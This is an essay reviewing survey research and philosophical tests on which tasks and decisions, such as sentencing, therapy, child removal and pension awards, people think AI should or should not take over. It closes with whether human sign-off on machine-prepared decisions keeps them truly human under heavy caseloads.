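*Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026) describes a study in which each participant read standard descriptions of ten randomly chosen occupations. For each one, they said whether AI with its current capabilities should assist workers with the core tasks, and whether it should take those tasks over completely. They then imagined an AI that outperformed people at those tasks for much less money, and answered again. A majority supported full automation in 30.0% of occupations with current AI, and in 58.3% with the better and cheaper AI.

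Friis and Riley conclude that most resistance depends on what people think AI can do, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Automation lacked majority support in 70% of occupations with today's AI, and in 42% if AI were better and cheaper. About three-fifths of the occupations that people wouldn't automate today therefore still lacked majority support, so the figures don't quite show that most resistance depends on AI's abilities. But support may have risen in many of these occupations without reaching half, so the conclusion could still be right about individual people.

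Friis and Riley measured principled resistance separately, with a scale of moral repugnance. Participants responded to seven statements about each job, such as that it should "remain off-limits to machines" however advanced AI becomes, and that they would feel betrayed to find AI doing it. Their responses were averaged into a score from 1 to 7. An occupation counted as morally repugnant to automate if the whole 95% confidence interval for its average score lay above the midpoint of 4. About 12% of the 940 occupations, or roughly 113, met this test.

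*Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post about the study, gives scores of 5.91 for clergy, 5.86 for childcare workers and 5.64 for marriage and family therapists. File clerks scored 2.17. Athletes scored 5.52, although machines have been faster than runners for well over a century, so that objection can't be about performance. Administrative law judges and similar officials scored 5.62, so the public seems to reject machines in that role almost as firmly as it rejects machine clergy. In the United States, these judges hear large numbers of appeals about matters such as disability benefits, which is close to the high-volume work Huq thought machines might do well.

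The 12% figure is imprecise because each occupation had only about 25 raters, which makes the confidence intervals wide. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 1.8, an occupation averaging 4.6 would still count as ambivalent, and a larger survey would probably have moved some such occupations into the repugnant group. The statement about betrayal, however, may make the figure too high. A patient who discovers that his therapist was a program may feel betrayed because nobody told him, and honest labelling would prevent that.

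An occupation is also a bundle of tasks, and someone who would never let a machine hear confession may be happy for it to organise the church's rotas. Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications professionals what they would use AI for, and found that they would use it for some tasks but not others. One academic would let it pick out the key points for a lecture but not write the whole lecture, because "That wouldn't be my contribution".

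### What makes a use unacceptable?

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked people about 100 uses of AI, rather than about whole jobs. Each of the 589 American participants rated 12 uses from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), with 4 as neutral. They also ticked which of five qualities they thought each use had. The table gives the average ratings for some of the uses and the share of people who ticked each quality.

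| Use of AI | Rating | Risky | Beneficial | Dishonest | Unnatural | Reduces accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal sentencing without human review | 1.85 | 91% | 20% | 39% | 50% | 62% |
| Robot caring for children | 1.89 | 86% | 15% | 11% | 78% | 47% |
| Deciding asylum and immigration cases | 2.42 | 77% | 29% | 41% | 46% | 72% |
| Judging small claims and civil disputes | 2.64 | 68% | 26% | 25% | 50% | 67% |
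| Robot caring for an elderly parent | 2.82 | 68% | 43% | 14% | 55% | 43% |
| Spiritual guidance | 3.03 | 33% | 27% | 12% | 73% | 20% |
| AI psychologist as main mental health support | 3.14 | 81% | 35% | 4% | 42% | 31% |
| Deciding eligibility for benefits | 3.59 | 49% | 51% | 21% | 20% | 60% |
| Issuing traffic tickets | 3.70 | 55% | 56% | 27% | 25% | 52% |
| Emotional support in a personal crisis | 4.25 | 37% | 62% | 4% | 58% | 20% |

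To test whether the five qualities could predict the ratings, the researchers fitted an equation to 99 of the uses, predicted the average rating of the remaining one, and repeated this for all 100. The predictions explained 91.4% of the variance in the average ratings. Risk and benefit alone explained 69.6%, so people seem to care about more than the likely harms and gains.

For the 40 uses by organisations, including courts, the fitted equation was:

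$$\text{rating} = 5.92 - 1.64R + 1.05B - 2.27D - 2.62U - 0.99A$$

Here $R$, $B$, $D$, $U$ and $A$ are the shares of people who called the use risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural and a threat to accountability. For criminal sentencing, the equation gives 1.83, and the actual rating was 1.85. We can also use it to estimate how much a better machine would help. If nobody thought AI sentencing was risky and everybody thought it beneficial, the predicted rating would rise to 4.16, barely above neutral, because the other three worries would remain. This estimate is rough because the equation describes how uses differ from one another, which may not be how opinion of one use would change, and because the effect of benefit was not statistically significant for organisations.

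People who already dislike a use may also tick every bad quality on the list, which would make the qualities look like causes of the dislike when they are partly effects. Eriksson and colleagues checked for this by giving equal weight to the ticks of people who accepted a use and people who rejected it. The five qualities then explained 46.6% of the variance, down from 91.4% but still substantial. The 91.4% also applies only to averages. Differences between uses accounted for 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings, so the equation poorly predicts what any one American thinks.

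Automating clergy received a higher repugnance score than automating judges in Friis and Riley's survey, but Eriksson's participants found AI spiritual guidance more acceptable than an AI judge in small claims. The two studies' scales aren't comparable, and their questions also differ. Automating the clergy would take priests away from whole congregations, whereas one person can ask a chatbot about God without taking a priest away from anyone else.

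### Equally accurate machines

In *We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning*, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked 150 Americans to choose between three imaginary AI systems that were equally accurate. The first couldn't explain how it reached its answers. The second could, but its reasoning might feel foreign to a human. The third explained itself accurately and reasoned as a thoughtful, informed person would. A statistically significant majority preferred this human-like system in five of 16 kinds of task, including bail decisions, medical allocation, military targeting and advice on moral dilemmas. Participants leaned towards the system with unfamiliar reasoning for troubleshooting software and flagging card fraud.

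The bail result suggests that people partly want a judge to reason in a certain way, which a machine might one day do. But nobody in the study could choose a human judge, so it doesn't show whether such a machine would satisfy people. The wording also made the choice rather easy by describing one option as "thoughtful" and the other as "foreign".

The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports four studies with more than 2,600 participants, who trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones. They distrusted the AI most when it gave utilitarian advice, which recommends whatever produces the best overall outcome.

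When people explain a refusal in their own words, they often cite a rule. *Diverse Perspectives on AI* (Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues, 2025) asked 197 people about ten uses of AI, including an AI lawyer and an AI primary school teacher. Those who thought a use unacceptable relied more on rules, such as that some work needs a human for empathy or interaction, and less on costs and benefits. An AI model classified the answers, after the researchers had compared its work with 100 answers labelled by people. However, the rule may come after the refusal. Someone who feels uneasy about an AI teacher and has to give a reason may cite a principle because it is easier to put into words than the unease.

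In research quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), psychologists surveyed representative samples of Americans, and most of those who opposed AI said they would still oppose it if it proved safe and beneficial. People's moral views of AI in art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions also tended to go together, which the researchers interpret as a single general stance. This is compatible with the wide gap between priests and file clerks in Friis and Riley's survey, because a woman who is more hostile than her neighbour to AI in every job may still agree with him that a robot priest is worse than a robot clerk. But if her objection to AI judges is part of a general hostility, it may have little to do with judging. In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) grants that refusing AI on principle could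 be reasonable, but asks whether it actually is. People who moralise AI in this way are a minority, according to the essay's introduction.

### Would other countries draw the same line?

Most of this evidence is American, and Americans may be unusually pessimistic about new technology. *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024) reports a survey of more than 9,000 workers in several countries. They were generally more positive than negative about how new technology affects their work, and Americans were the most pessimistic. But the survey asked about things such as pay, safety and job security, and a worker who expects a raise from automation may still want a human judge.

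Eriksson and colleagues describe a German survey by Philipp Brauner and others, in which perceived risk and benefit almost fully explained how people valued 71 AI scenarios. The Germans may seem more practical than the Americans partly because most of these scenarios were about what AI might be able to do or bring about, which gives people less reason to think about dishonesty or accountability. Eriksson and colleagues also cite a deliberative poll, in which people learn about a subject and discuss it before answering. Participants were more willing to accept AI for settling refugees and for welfare-to-work programmes than for parole decisions.

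In Durham, Vos said there was much less scepticism outside Europe about using AI in judicial decisions, and mentioned China in particular. He was describing what courts and governments do, which is weak evidence of what their citizens would choose.

### Speed cameras

Vos's school debate about speed cameras is a good reason to doubt what people say they will never accept. Most of the pupils saw the cameras as an intolerable restriction on liberty, but drivers now put up with them, and Vos added that people have also come to accept street cameras and even facial recognition. If a researcher had asked those pupils whether traffic policing should stay off limits to machines, however advanced the machines became, many would probably have said yes. Such an answer is partly a prediction, which may be wrong, about what the person will accept in the future.

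The example doesn't show that the pupils were wrong to object. People also get used to bad arrangements, and Vos remarked that much of what they accept "passes under the radar", which suggests that many drivers never decided in favour of the cameras. The change wasn't inevitable, since several American states still forbid speed cameras. A camera only measures speed, which is very different from deciding whether a mother should keep her child.

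Majorities have been badly wrong about moral questions before. Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958, and 94% did in 2021, but such marriages were no more wrong in 1958 than they are now. Some objections to AI also rest on mistakes. Purcell and Bonnefon's participants, for example, wrongly believed that their own morals were too unusual for a machine to score. But a patient who turns away a program out of prejudice, unlike one who turns away a black doctor, wrongs nobody unless the program can be wronged.

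Refusing a machine can still hurt other people, such as by making them wait longer for a decision. It may also distribute the job losses from automation unfairly. Friis and Riley found that the occupations where people resist AI tend to pay more and disproportionately employ white and female workers. A government that protected all of these occupations would shield many well-paid professionals while file clerks lost their jobs.

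Survey respondents may also be unable to imagine the AI they are asked about. Friis and Riley asked participants to picture an AI that outperformed therapists. Someone who thinks a good therapist has to care about her patients may find such an AI inconceivable, and answer instead about an uncaring machine that does the job badly. In an older YouGov poll, Americans said by 54% to 22% that they didn't think AI could learn to be moral. People who believe this and refuse an AI judge may be objecting that it would judge badly, even when they state their objection as a principle.

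Repeating Friis and Riley's survey as AI improves would help separate objections of principle from doubts about AI's ability. If therapy and judging still score high on repugnance among people who have seen AI do them well, the objection is probably one of principle. Repeating the survey would also test Huq's suspicion that the wish for a human is a taste the next generation may not share. It wouldn't show that the principle is correct, because wider agreement doesn't make it true that a defendant is owed a person who bears the weight of his sentence, as Susienka claims.

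### Reasons to respect a refusal anyway

A refusal can matter even if it rests on a mistake. Vos told his Durham audience that in cases about children or the end of life, whether society accepts and empathises with the outcome may matter more than whether the court got the right answer. A court also needs the losing side to obey it. If many parents thought a machine's custody ruling didn't count, more of them would ignore it or hide the child, and an accurate ruling would then protect the child less well than a slightly worse one from a judge. This is a good reason to keep human judges for now, but it would no longer apply if parents came to accept machine rulings.

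Whether therapy or comforting helps depends partly on how the person reacts to it. In their labelling studies, Rubin and colleagues found that the same words seem less supportive when people think a machine wrote them. A patient who objects to an AI therapist will probably benefit less from one, so a clinic that ignored her objection would be giving her worse treatment.

Citizens are also entitled to a say in how courts and public offices treat them. A parliament could keep human judges because voters want them, without having to prove that machines judge badly. But a vote after a public debate should count for more than a survey, where people answer in a few seconds and give up nothing. Friis and Riley's participants imagined a cheaper machine, but nobody asked them to wait an extra year for a hearing in exchange for a human judge.

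A majority also has a stronger claim over some acts than others. A criminal court passes sentence in the public's name, so the public has good grounds to decide who does it. A lonely man's choice to confide in a machine is much more his own business. Most people might never do it themselves, but their distaste is a poor reason to stop him, particularly if he can't find a human therapist.

### What people say and what they do

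Many people, including many American teenagers, already confide in machines, yet therapists are among the workers American adults are least willing to replace. These attitudes can be consistent, because a woman can talk to a chatbot at midnight and still object when her clinic replaces its therapists with one. People can also sensibly use a system they would rather nobody had built, and Mun and colleagues allowed for this by asking separately whether a system should be developed and whether people would use it.

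Eriksson and colleagues' figures suggest that some uses of AI are spreading despite disapproval. People rated relying on AI for medical advice without consulting a professional well on the unacceptable side, at 2.98 on average. Yet they reported slightly more experience of it than of relying on AI for emotional support (2.20 against 2.13 on a five-point scale), which they rated as acceptable. These are averages, so the people who rely on AI for medical advice may not be the ones who disapprove of it.

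The uses people had most experience of were generally also the most accepted, with a correlation of around 0.7. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that acceptance leads to use and use leads to more acceptance, which is roughly what happened with speed cameras. But they surveyed people only once, so they can't tell how much of the link arises because experience changes people's minds and how much because enthusiasts try things first. The link between a person's own experience and acceptance also held, more weakly, for uses by organisations. People often encounter these without choosing to, so enthusiasm is less likely to explain the whole link.

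People's choices are also an imperfect guide to what they want. A man who tells a chatbot about his divorce because the wait for a therapist is five months has shown that he prefers the chatbot to nothing. To find out whether he prefers it to a therapist, someone would have to offer him both on the same evening at the same price.

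## Where could the line be drawn?

A court or clinic that is thinking of buying an AI system can't wait for public opinion to settle. It needs a rule that its staff can apply to the next case. Judges and philosophers have discussed several, which can be stated like this:

- Stakes: a person must decide if a mistake would do serious harm that nobody could put right.
- Evaluative output: a person must decide if the answer says what is good, deserved or suitable, as opposed to what is the case.
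- Hard choice: a person must decide if the values at stake differ so much in kind that neither option is better and the two aren't equal.
- Last resort: a person must decide if nobody can appeal to a human afterwards.
- Role: a person must decide if the task belongs to someone, such as a doctor or judge, whose role already creates duties to the person affected.
- Consent: a machine may decide only if the people affected have freely agreed, knowing what the alternative is.

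### How much could go wrong?

Many people would start by reserving high-stakes decisions for people. The philosopher Atay Kozlovski (2023) also considers this test first in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, but rejects it because people already let AI trade stocks, decide on bank loans and drive cars. Those examples show only what people tolerate, but they do point to a weakness in the test. Accuracy matters more when a mistake could kill someone, so the case for using a machine that makes fewer mistakes than people is strongest in the decisions that the test would reserve for people.

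Whether a mistake can be undone is a better guide, at least to where an office can safely try out a program. If a program underpays a pension by £20 a week for a year, the office can send the pensioner £1,040 with interest and correct the program. It can't make up for a mistake that keeps a child in care for a year in the same way, because her family can't get that time back.

The stakes can also determine how many safeguards a machine needs, rather than whether to use the machine. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) proposes that institutions apply its conditions for delegating work to AI more strictly as the stakes rise. These conditions include that people can object to a result, obtain a remedy, and fall back on other methods if they have come to depend on the machine too much.

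### Facts for the machine, values for the person

In a 2025 article, *What machines shouldn’t do*, the philosopher Scott Robbins argues that we must first decide which outputs to delegate to a machine at all. His rule is that machines should not evaluate. Researchers who want people to keep "meaningful human control" over machines, a phrase from arguments about autonomous weapons, usually ask instead how a person should supervise a machine or how it should explain itself.

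Robbins (2020), in *Meaningful human control over opaque machines*, would allow a program to describe but not to evaluate. Given a photograph, for example, the program could report that it shows a man indoors with a black bag. It could not call him "suspicious", which philosophers call a thick evaluative term because it both describes and judges, or "bad", a thin term that judges him and describes almost nothing. The program could report that the man was alone and loitering, and a guard would decide whether that made him suspicious.

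Robbins cares about who uses such words because they can do harm. He imagines residents of a white neighbourhood who keep calling the police about a "suspicious" man only because he is black. The police stop him, and he learns that the neighbourhood doesn't want people like him. The residents can be held accountable for using the word. If a machine had applied it for reasons nobody could see, people would have lost control over what counts as suspicious.

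The first of the 2025 article's four reasons for the rule is that nobody can measure how well a machine evaluates. *When is Explainable AI Useful?* (Robbins, 2025) develops this by separating outputs that someone can verify from outputs that nobody can. When a program classifies a mole as cancerous, a biopsy will show whether it was right. When it recommends a chess move, players can see whether the move led to a win. Robbins illustrates the distinction with two questions he might ask his daughter. If she says she has cleaned her room, he can look, but if she says that school was "great", he can only ask what made it great.

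Some hiring programs label applicants "good candidates", a label like "great". Robbins argues that an employer can't verify it by waiting to see how the new employee gets on, because a terrible candidate may happen to do well and the employer may have turned down a better one. Hiring committees also reasonably disagree about what makes a candidate good. Some academics count an applicant's citations, while others prefer to read a sample of her writing.

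His first two points hold for one employee but not for a large group. Suppose a company fills 200 similar jobs, choosing at random whether the program or a committee picks each person, and compares the two groups after two years. Lucky hires would be about equally common in both, and both methods would have missed some better applicants. The company would learn which method did better on whatever it measured, such as sales or how many people had stayed. But it would still have had to decide that a good employee is one who sells a lot and stays, and the trial can't test that decision.

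*Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), a paper about organisations, distinguishes evaluation, which is assessing how something performs against a criterion, from judgement, which is deciding which grounds matter and what to conclude from them. A machine can establish that a proposal meets a written standard without establishing that the standard covers what the organisation ought to care about. Robbins's first reason is convincing for choosing a standard, but much less so for applying one that people have already chosen. That reason also applies to human judges and committees, whose evaluations nobody can verify either.

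The other reasons therefore have to explain why a person may evaluate and a machine may not. Robbins's second reason, an objection of principle, is that machines lack the moral agency that evaluating requires. The third is that machines should not be in a position to change our values. *Recommending Ourselves to Death* (2023), from CASSIS, a research centre at the University of Bonn, summarises an earlier chapter by Robbins. It gives the example of YouTube, which changed its recommendations explicitly to "expand our tastes". What people then watch feeds back into what the algorithm recommends. A sentencing program could have a similar effect if judges gradually came to think of its usual sentence for burglary as the fair one.

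Finally, Robbins argues that we assess an evaluation by the considerations behind it, which contemporary AI can't provide. Some software estimates how much each piece of information contributed to a program's answer, but Robbins compares relying on this software to accepting someone's English translation of a German sentence when you know no German. Even if the estimate were correct, a hiring committee would learn only that the program gave weight to some feature, but the committee needs to know why that feature should count.

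A language model can at least answer that question in ordinary words, and a committee can assess its argument as it would a colleague's. Robbins could reply, as Afrouzi does about machine judges, that the argument may have had nothing to do with the model's choice. But Robbins is writing about contemporary AI, and this objection would not apply to a machine that reliably gave its real reasons.

### Words that do both

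The main difficulty with Robbins's rule is that many useful outputs mix description and evaluation. Even "loitering", one of his examples of a safe label, usually means standing about without a good reason, and in some places it is an offence. So when a program applies this label, its output includes a small judgement about how people ought to behave in public.

Programmers can sometimes separate description from evaluation. A program can show that 30 of 100 similar defendants reoffended and leave a judge to decide whether that is a "high" risk. In other cases, the output is useful because it combines the two. A nurse who sees the word "urgent" beside a patient's name can act at once. If the program gave her 40 test results instead, it would leave the evaluation to her, but the patient might die while she read them.

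Choosing which facts to report is also partly evaluative. A program that summarises a defendant's life in a page has to treat some things as important, and it could leave a judge with a very poor opinion of him without using any evaluative words. If the rule forbids this kind of selection, it rules out most summaries, but if the rule allows it, a machine can influence the evaluation while appearing only to describe.

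Robbins suggested a narrower rule in his dissertation, *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism* (2021), focused mainly on value judgements with morally significant consequences, such as detaining someone as a suspected terrorist. It would let a program call a film good or a road dangerous. This rule is more practical, but it again depends on the stakes, because somebody has to decide which consequences are significant enough.

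### When neither option is better

Kozlovski thinks the line depends on how the options compare, an idea he takes from Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford. He also rejects keeping personal decisions for people and giving impersonal ones to machines. If a machine could find the ideal job for someone, he thinks it would be absurd to ignore its advice just because the choice was personal. And some impersonal questions may have no correct answer, such as whether scarce health care should go to the people who are worst off or to those who would benefit most.

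Most theories of choice assume that one option must be better than, worse than, or equal to another. Kozlovski asks us to imagine someone choosing between a secure job as an accountant and an insecure one as a musician, who concludes that neither is better. If the two jobs were equal, an extra $500 a year would make the accounting job better than the musician's. But a small raise needn't settle a choice between security and art, so the jobs can't be equal. Chang calls such options "on a par".

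Chang thinks neither job is better, but a sceptic could say that one is and the person choosing doesn't know which. Someone who is very unsure how two jobs compare wouldn't expect $500 to settle it either. If the sceptic is right, a well-informed machine might find out which job is better.

In Chang's view, a person whose options are on a par has to commit herself to one of them. If she commits herself to music, she creates a reason to choose it that she didn't have before. Kozlovski says that people who face such choices are "not detectives but authors". In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with Oxford's student newspaper Cherwell, Chang says people can also drift into whatever is easiest, but that machines can't make the commitment for them. A machine might predict the commitment correctly, but according to *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI,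 she thinks its values would still differ from ours if nobody had actually made the commitment.

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) quotes Chang's rule that in a hard choice "a machine should halt its processing and await human input", but agrees only in part, because it holds that picking arbitrarily is sometimes permissible. A program that picked a week by the sea over a week in the mountains, for example, would take little control over anyone's life. The rule also requires a machine to recognise hard choices, and Chang says current designs leave no room for them. She is leading a project on the problem with a British government research grant, according to *The Parity Model* from Oxford's Faculty of Law.

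This test narrows down which person should decide. If a woman has to choose between two careers, her doctor or an official has no more right than a machine to commit her to one. It is less clear who should decide when a choice affects several people. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) extends Chang's idea to groups and concludes that hard choices become political, because the people have different interests and unequal power. A judge who must choose between a child's safety and the child's ties to her family is committing other people to the outcome, and needs some authority from the public to do it.

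### Appeals, roles and consent

Vos used the last-resort test in Durham to explain why judges are special. Someone who disagrees with a government office or a large company can go to court, and a client who doubts a machine's legal advice can ask a human lawyer, but a court's decision is "the end of the road". He also recognised that if a human judge will hear an appeal, many people will ask why a machine shouldn't decide first. In that case, his test protects only the final decision, and most people never get that far.

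A role test begins with the duties that come with a job. A judge has to hear both sides, and a doctor has to put the patient's interests first. Susienka relies on roles like these when she says who must bear the weight of a grave decision. *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships* (Jadad, 2026) gives examples that fit the test well, including a senior doctor discussing irreversible options with a cancer patient and a chief executive who has decided to close a factory and must face its workers. Jadad would keep AI out of these conversations altogether.

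The test is good at identifying what someone might lose, but it doesn't show that only a human can provide it. A machine can read both sides' arguments, but whether it can hear them in the sense that matters to the two sides depends on the arguments about respect and answerability. Institutions can also redefine roles. Customers who once expected a bank manager to know them now borrow from a bank without one, and few would say that the bank has broken a duty.

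Consent leaves the choice to the people affected. Vos told law teachers in April 2026 that courts would at first use machines for routine rulings only if the parties agreed. He expected such agreement to become routine quickly because a machine's ruling is so much faster and cheaper. If he is right, consent will protect people less over time, because a litigant who signs the same form as everyone else and has never met anyone who refused may not realise she has a choice.

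### Eight cases

The table applies the rules to eight cases, assuming a human judge will hear an appeal from any court decision or pension award. "Mixed" means the answer depends on the details, or the rule gives part of the case to humans and part to AI.

| Case | Stakes | Evaluative output | Hard choice | Last resort | Role | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pension amount | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine, if the pensioner agrees |
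| Injury damages | Machine | Mixed | Machine | Machine | Person | Machine, if both sides agree |
| Small claim | Machine | Mixed | Machine | Machine | Person | Machine, if both sides agree |
| Removing a child | Person | Person | Mixed | Machine | Person | Person |
| Ending life support | Person | Person | Mixed | Person | Person | Person, unless the patient agreed earlier |
| Mitigation in sentencing | Person | Person | Mixed | Machine | Person | Machine, if defence and prosecution agree |
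| Therapy session | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Machine | Person | Machine, if the patient agrees |
| Letter of condolence | Machine | Mixed | Machine | Machine | Person | Machine, if the recipient agrees |

The pension is the easiest case. Only the consent test would require an office to ask pensioners before letting a program do the arithmetic, and asking them all would achieve very little. The tests come closest to agreeing on human judgement in the case of life support. It is the only case the last-resort test reserves for a person, because no appeal can help a patient who has died. The "mixed" entry is there because some of these decisions aren't hard in Chang's sense. If a patient left clear instructions, she has already chosen between a longer life and a more dignified death, so her doctor doesn't have to.

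The tests disagree about injury damages. Lost earnings are a matter of fact, but setting a sum for pain means judging what pain deserves. It also looks like a hard choice, because no amount of money is naturally equal to a broken back. But courts have made that choice for generations, and a judge today mostly follows earlier awards. A machine that does the same is applying a standard that people chose, which is why Vos can call the task mechanical. An injury unlike any in the earlier cases would still need a person. Only the role test reserves the ordinary award for a judge, which seems too strict when a claimant wants to be paid quickly.

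A small claim may be less suitable for a machine than its name suggests. If a customer says that a builder never turned up and the builder says he did, phone records may settle it. But if they disagree about whether he did the work with *reasonable* care, the court has to evaluate how he did it. Even then, a mistake would cost only money, and both sides could agree beforehand to let a machine decide. If the customer is suing for £300, insisting on a judge just because "reasonable" calls for evaluation might leave him unable to afford a hearing.

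An appeal makes a machine's decision safer only if it comes before the harm or if the harm can be undone. Suppose a machine orders a two-year-old girl to be placed with foster parents, and a human judge reverses the order eight months later. By then she has spent up to a quarter of her life with another family and may no longer recognise her father. Mitigation in sentencing raises the same problem, because a prisoner who wins his appeal may already have served most of the sentence.

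The tests' results differ most for therapy. A breathing exercise is low-stakes and mostly descriptive, and a patient can agree to learn it from a program. If she becomes suicidal, the stakes test requires a person. If she asks whether to leave her husband, she may be facing a hard choice. Under Kozlovski's argument, she should then make the decision herself, and a human therapist who made it for her would damage her control of her life as much as a machine would. A patient who is well enough to choose can use a program for exercises and see a therapist for the rest.

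Only the role test firmly reserves a letter of condolence for a person, and only if friendship counts as a role. The letter can do little harm, and nobody will want to appeal against it. "He was a kind man" is an evaluation, but Robbins treats generated text separately and thinks it succeeds if it serves the writer's purpose. By that standard, a machine's letter succeeds if it comforts the widow. The consent test can't really be applied, because a friend who asked the widow whether she would mind hearing from a program instead would already have hurt her. Most of these tests are about who should decide something, so they don't account for an act whose value depends on who performs it.

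### The job, the decision or the step?

Several entries are mixed because the cases include different kinds of work. The surveys that asked about whole occupations had the same problem, since a priest's job, for example, also includes drawing up rotas. A rule for whole jobs would either require a judge to type her own orders or allow a machine to do all of her work.

A single decision is a better unit, but it can also be too large. Jadad applies his framework to what he calls a bounded mandate, a specific decision, task or responsibility within an organisation. He points out that people and machines may share the work differently at each stage. A company's board might make the first judgement itself, explore the options with an AI, and leave the execution to a system that hardly anyone can challenge.

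Rules for each step are the most precise, but a manager who wants to automate a decision can divide it until every piece looks like clerical work, and a machine can then complete all the pieces without anyone making the decision. Early steps also limit later ones. Jadad warns that a decision can look human-led when an AI has already framed the problem. Whoever makes the final decision therefore needs the power and time to reopen the earlier steps.

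### A child protection file

Suppose a teacher reports that a six-year-old girl has come to school hungry all week and has a bruise on her arm. Her family's file already contains 900 pages of notes from schools, doctors and the police. The table assigns each step in handling her case one of the five ways a person and a machine can share an act. The person makes the decision when the machine only provides information.

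| Step | Arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Put the file in date order and summarise it | The machine informs | Readers can compare each entry with the original |
| Move the report up the queue for a home visit | The machine decides subject to appeal | A manager can reverse it |
| Close the report without a visit | The machine informs | If this is a mistake, nobody may find out |
| Check an X-ray for old fractures | The machine recommends | A doctor can confirm a finding of fact |
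| Visit the home and talk to the girl | The machine informs | What matters most may not be in the file |
| Decide whether to remove her | The machine informs | The stakes are grave, the question is evaluative, and she can't consent |
| Write up the order once the judge has ruled | The machine decides subject to approval | The judge can compare it with her ruling |
| Tell the parents | The machine informs | They will have questions for someone who took part |
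| Send reminders of the next hearing | The machine decides alone | The court has already fixed the date |

The decisions to speed up a visit and to close a report use the same information, but mistakes in them have different consequences. A needless visit takes up a social worker's afternoon and upsets a family, while a report closed in error may leave a child in danger. Moving one child up the queue also moves another down, so the council would have to keep some visits in reserve or limit how many the machine could bring forward.

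Deciding whether to remove the girl involves several tasks. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* distinguishes a prediction, an evaluation against a criterion, a judgement about what matters, and an authorisation, which settles whether the grounds are strong enough to act on. A program might predict that two in ten children in similar homes will be seriously injured within a year. A social worker can check the home against a published list of what a child needs. But the judge still has to decide whether a 20% risk of injury justifies the certain loss of the girl's home and, if it does, order the removal. She couldn't learn how to weigh the risk against the loss by reading another thousand files.

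The summary is probably the most dangerous step to treat as clerical. If it omits a letter in which the girl's grandmother offers to take her in, the judge may never consider the best solution. Links to the original pages help only a reader who suspects something is missing. The parents are more likely to notice an omission, so the council should give them the summary before the hearing, with a lawyer to help them read it. A social worker should also ask the grandmother directly, because she may not have written a letter.

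### Who draws the line, and who can move it?

Everyone with the knowledge to draw these lines also has an interest in where they fall. The company that built the program knows its weaknesses but wants to sell it. The council knows the work but has a budget to meet, and its social workers may fear for their jobs. Parents whose children were taken into care, and adults who grew up in care, know things about removal that the others don't, though they won't all want the same rule.

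Weighing people's interests is political, so an elected legislature seems the right body to settle the most serious questions, such as whether only a human judge may remove a child from their family. It can't sensibly write rules for every reminder and X-ray, but a council could set those rules if it published them and consulted families first. Courts could then hear complaints that the council had divided the work so finely that no person really made the decision.

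Whoever draws a line should also record why. In *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, Davidovic (2023) identifies five purposes people commonly have in mind when they call for human control, and argues that different purposes need different institutions. If a doctor confirms X-ray findings only because the program makes mistakes, the council can reconsider that requirement once mistakes are rare enough. But if the reason for having a judge decide on a child's removal is that the family is owed someone who will answer for the decision, that reason still holds when the program becomes more accurate.

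If the reasons for a line are written down, people can decide in advance what evidence would move it. Suppose the program summarises 2,000 files a year, and social workers read a random 100 of them in full. If it omitted something important from 3% of files, they would have only about a 5% chance of finding no such omission in their sample ($0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$). Finding none would be good evidence that the true rate was below 3%. But 3% of 2,000 files is 60 families, and somebody has to decide whether 60 would be too many. That depends partly on how often tired social workers leave out something important themselves, which the council should measure in the same way.

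*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that include AI agents, proposes that each team keep a register of what it has delegated, how independently the AI may act, why, and how well the AI has done. It treats unrecorded delegation as a violation. It also requires that teams be able to take work back from the AI without friction or stigma, because organisations under pressure to produce more tend to keep delegating more. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* proposes that institutions record where people corrected the AI. Fewer corrections could mean that the AI has improved or that people have stopped checking, so the council would need the random sample to tell which.

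Lines can also move without anyone deciding to move them. Jadad describes how an organisation drifts from human-led to AI-led work as the system becomes more capable and people challenge it less, while job titles and signatures stay the same. A council could guard against this by giving each permission for AI to do a step an end date. Unless someone made the case for renewing it by then, the step would return to a person, and the council would have to keep enough trained staff to do it.

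## Does a human check keep the decision human?

A person can still approve, correct or reverse the machine's output under most arrangements a court or council might choose. Vos doubts that this will keep decisions under human control for long, because checking a machine's work properly can take as much effort as redoing it.

### 2.4 minutes a case

In Oxford, Vos credited part of this argument to Marc Clément, who presides over an administrative court in Lyon. Clément had observed that rules against fully automated decisions are easy to get round, because a machine can prepare a long list of pension or immigration decisions for an official to sign, and no government will pay for someone to check each one. Vos thinks judges will face the same pressure. If a machine writes a judgment in minutes and a judge needs days or weeks to check it, few litigants will want to wait once the machine has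 proved reliable. In his Sydney lecture, published as *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary* (2026), he predicted that a judge given 1,000 decisions will inevitably approve the machine's recommendations.

Suppose a benefits official has to approve 200 machine-prepared decisions in an eight-hour day, which gives her 2.4 minutes for each. If a claim takes 40 minutes to decide afresh, deciding all 200 herself would take nearly 17 working days. She could instead skim every file for one minute and spend the remaining 280 minutes working through seven files in full. But if the machine gets 5% of claims wrong, ten of the day's decisions are wrong, and seven files picked at random would include one of them only about once every three days.

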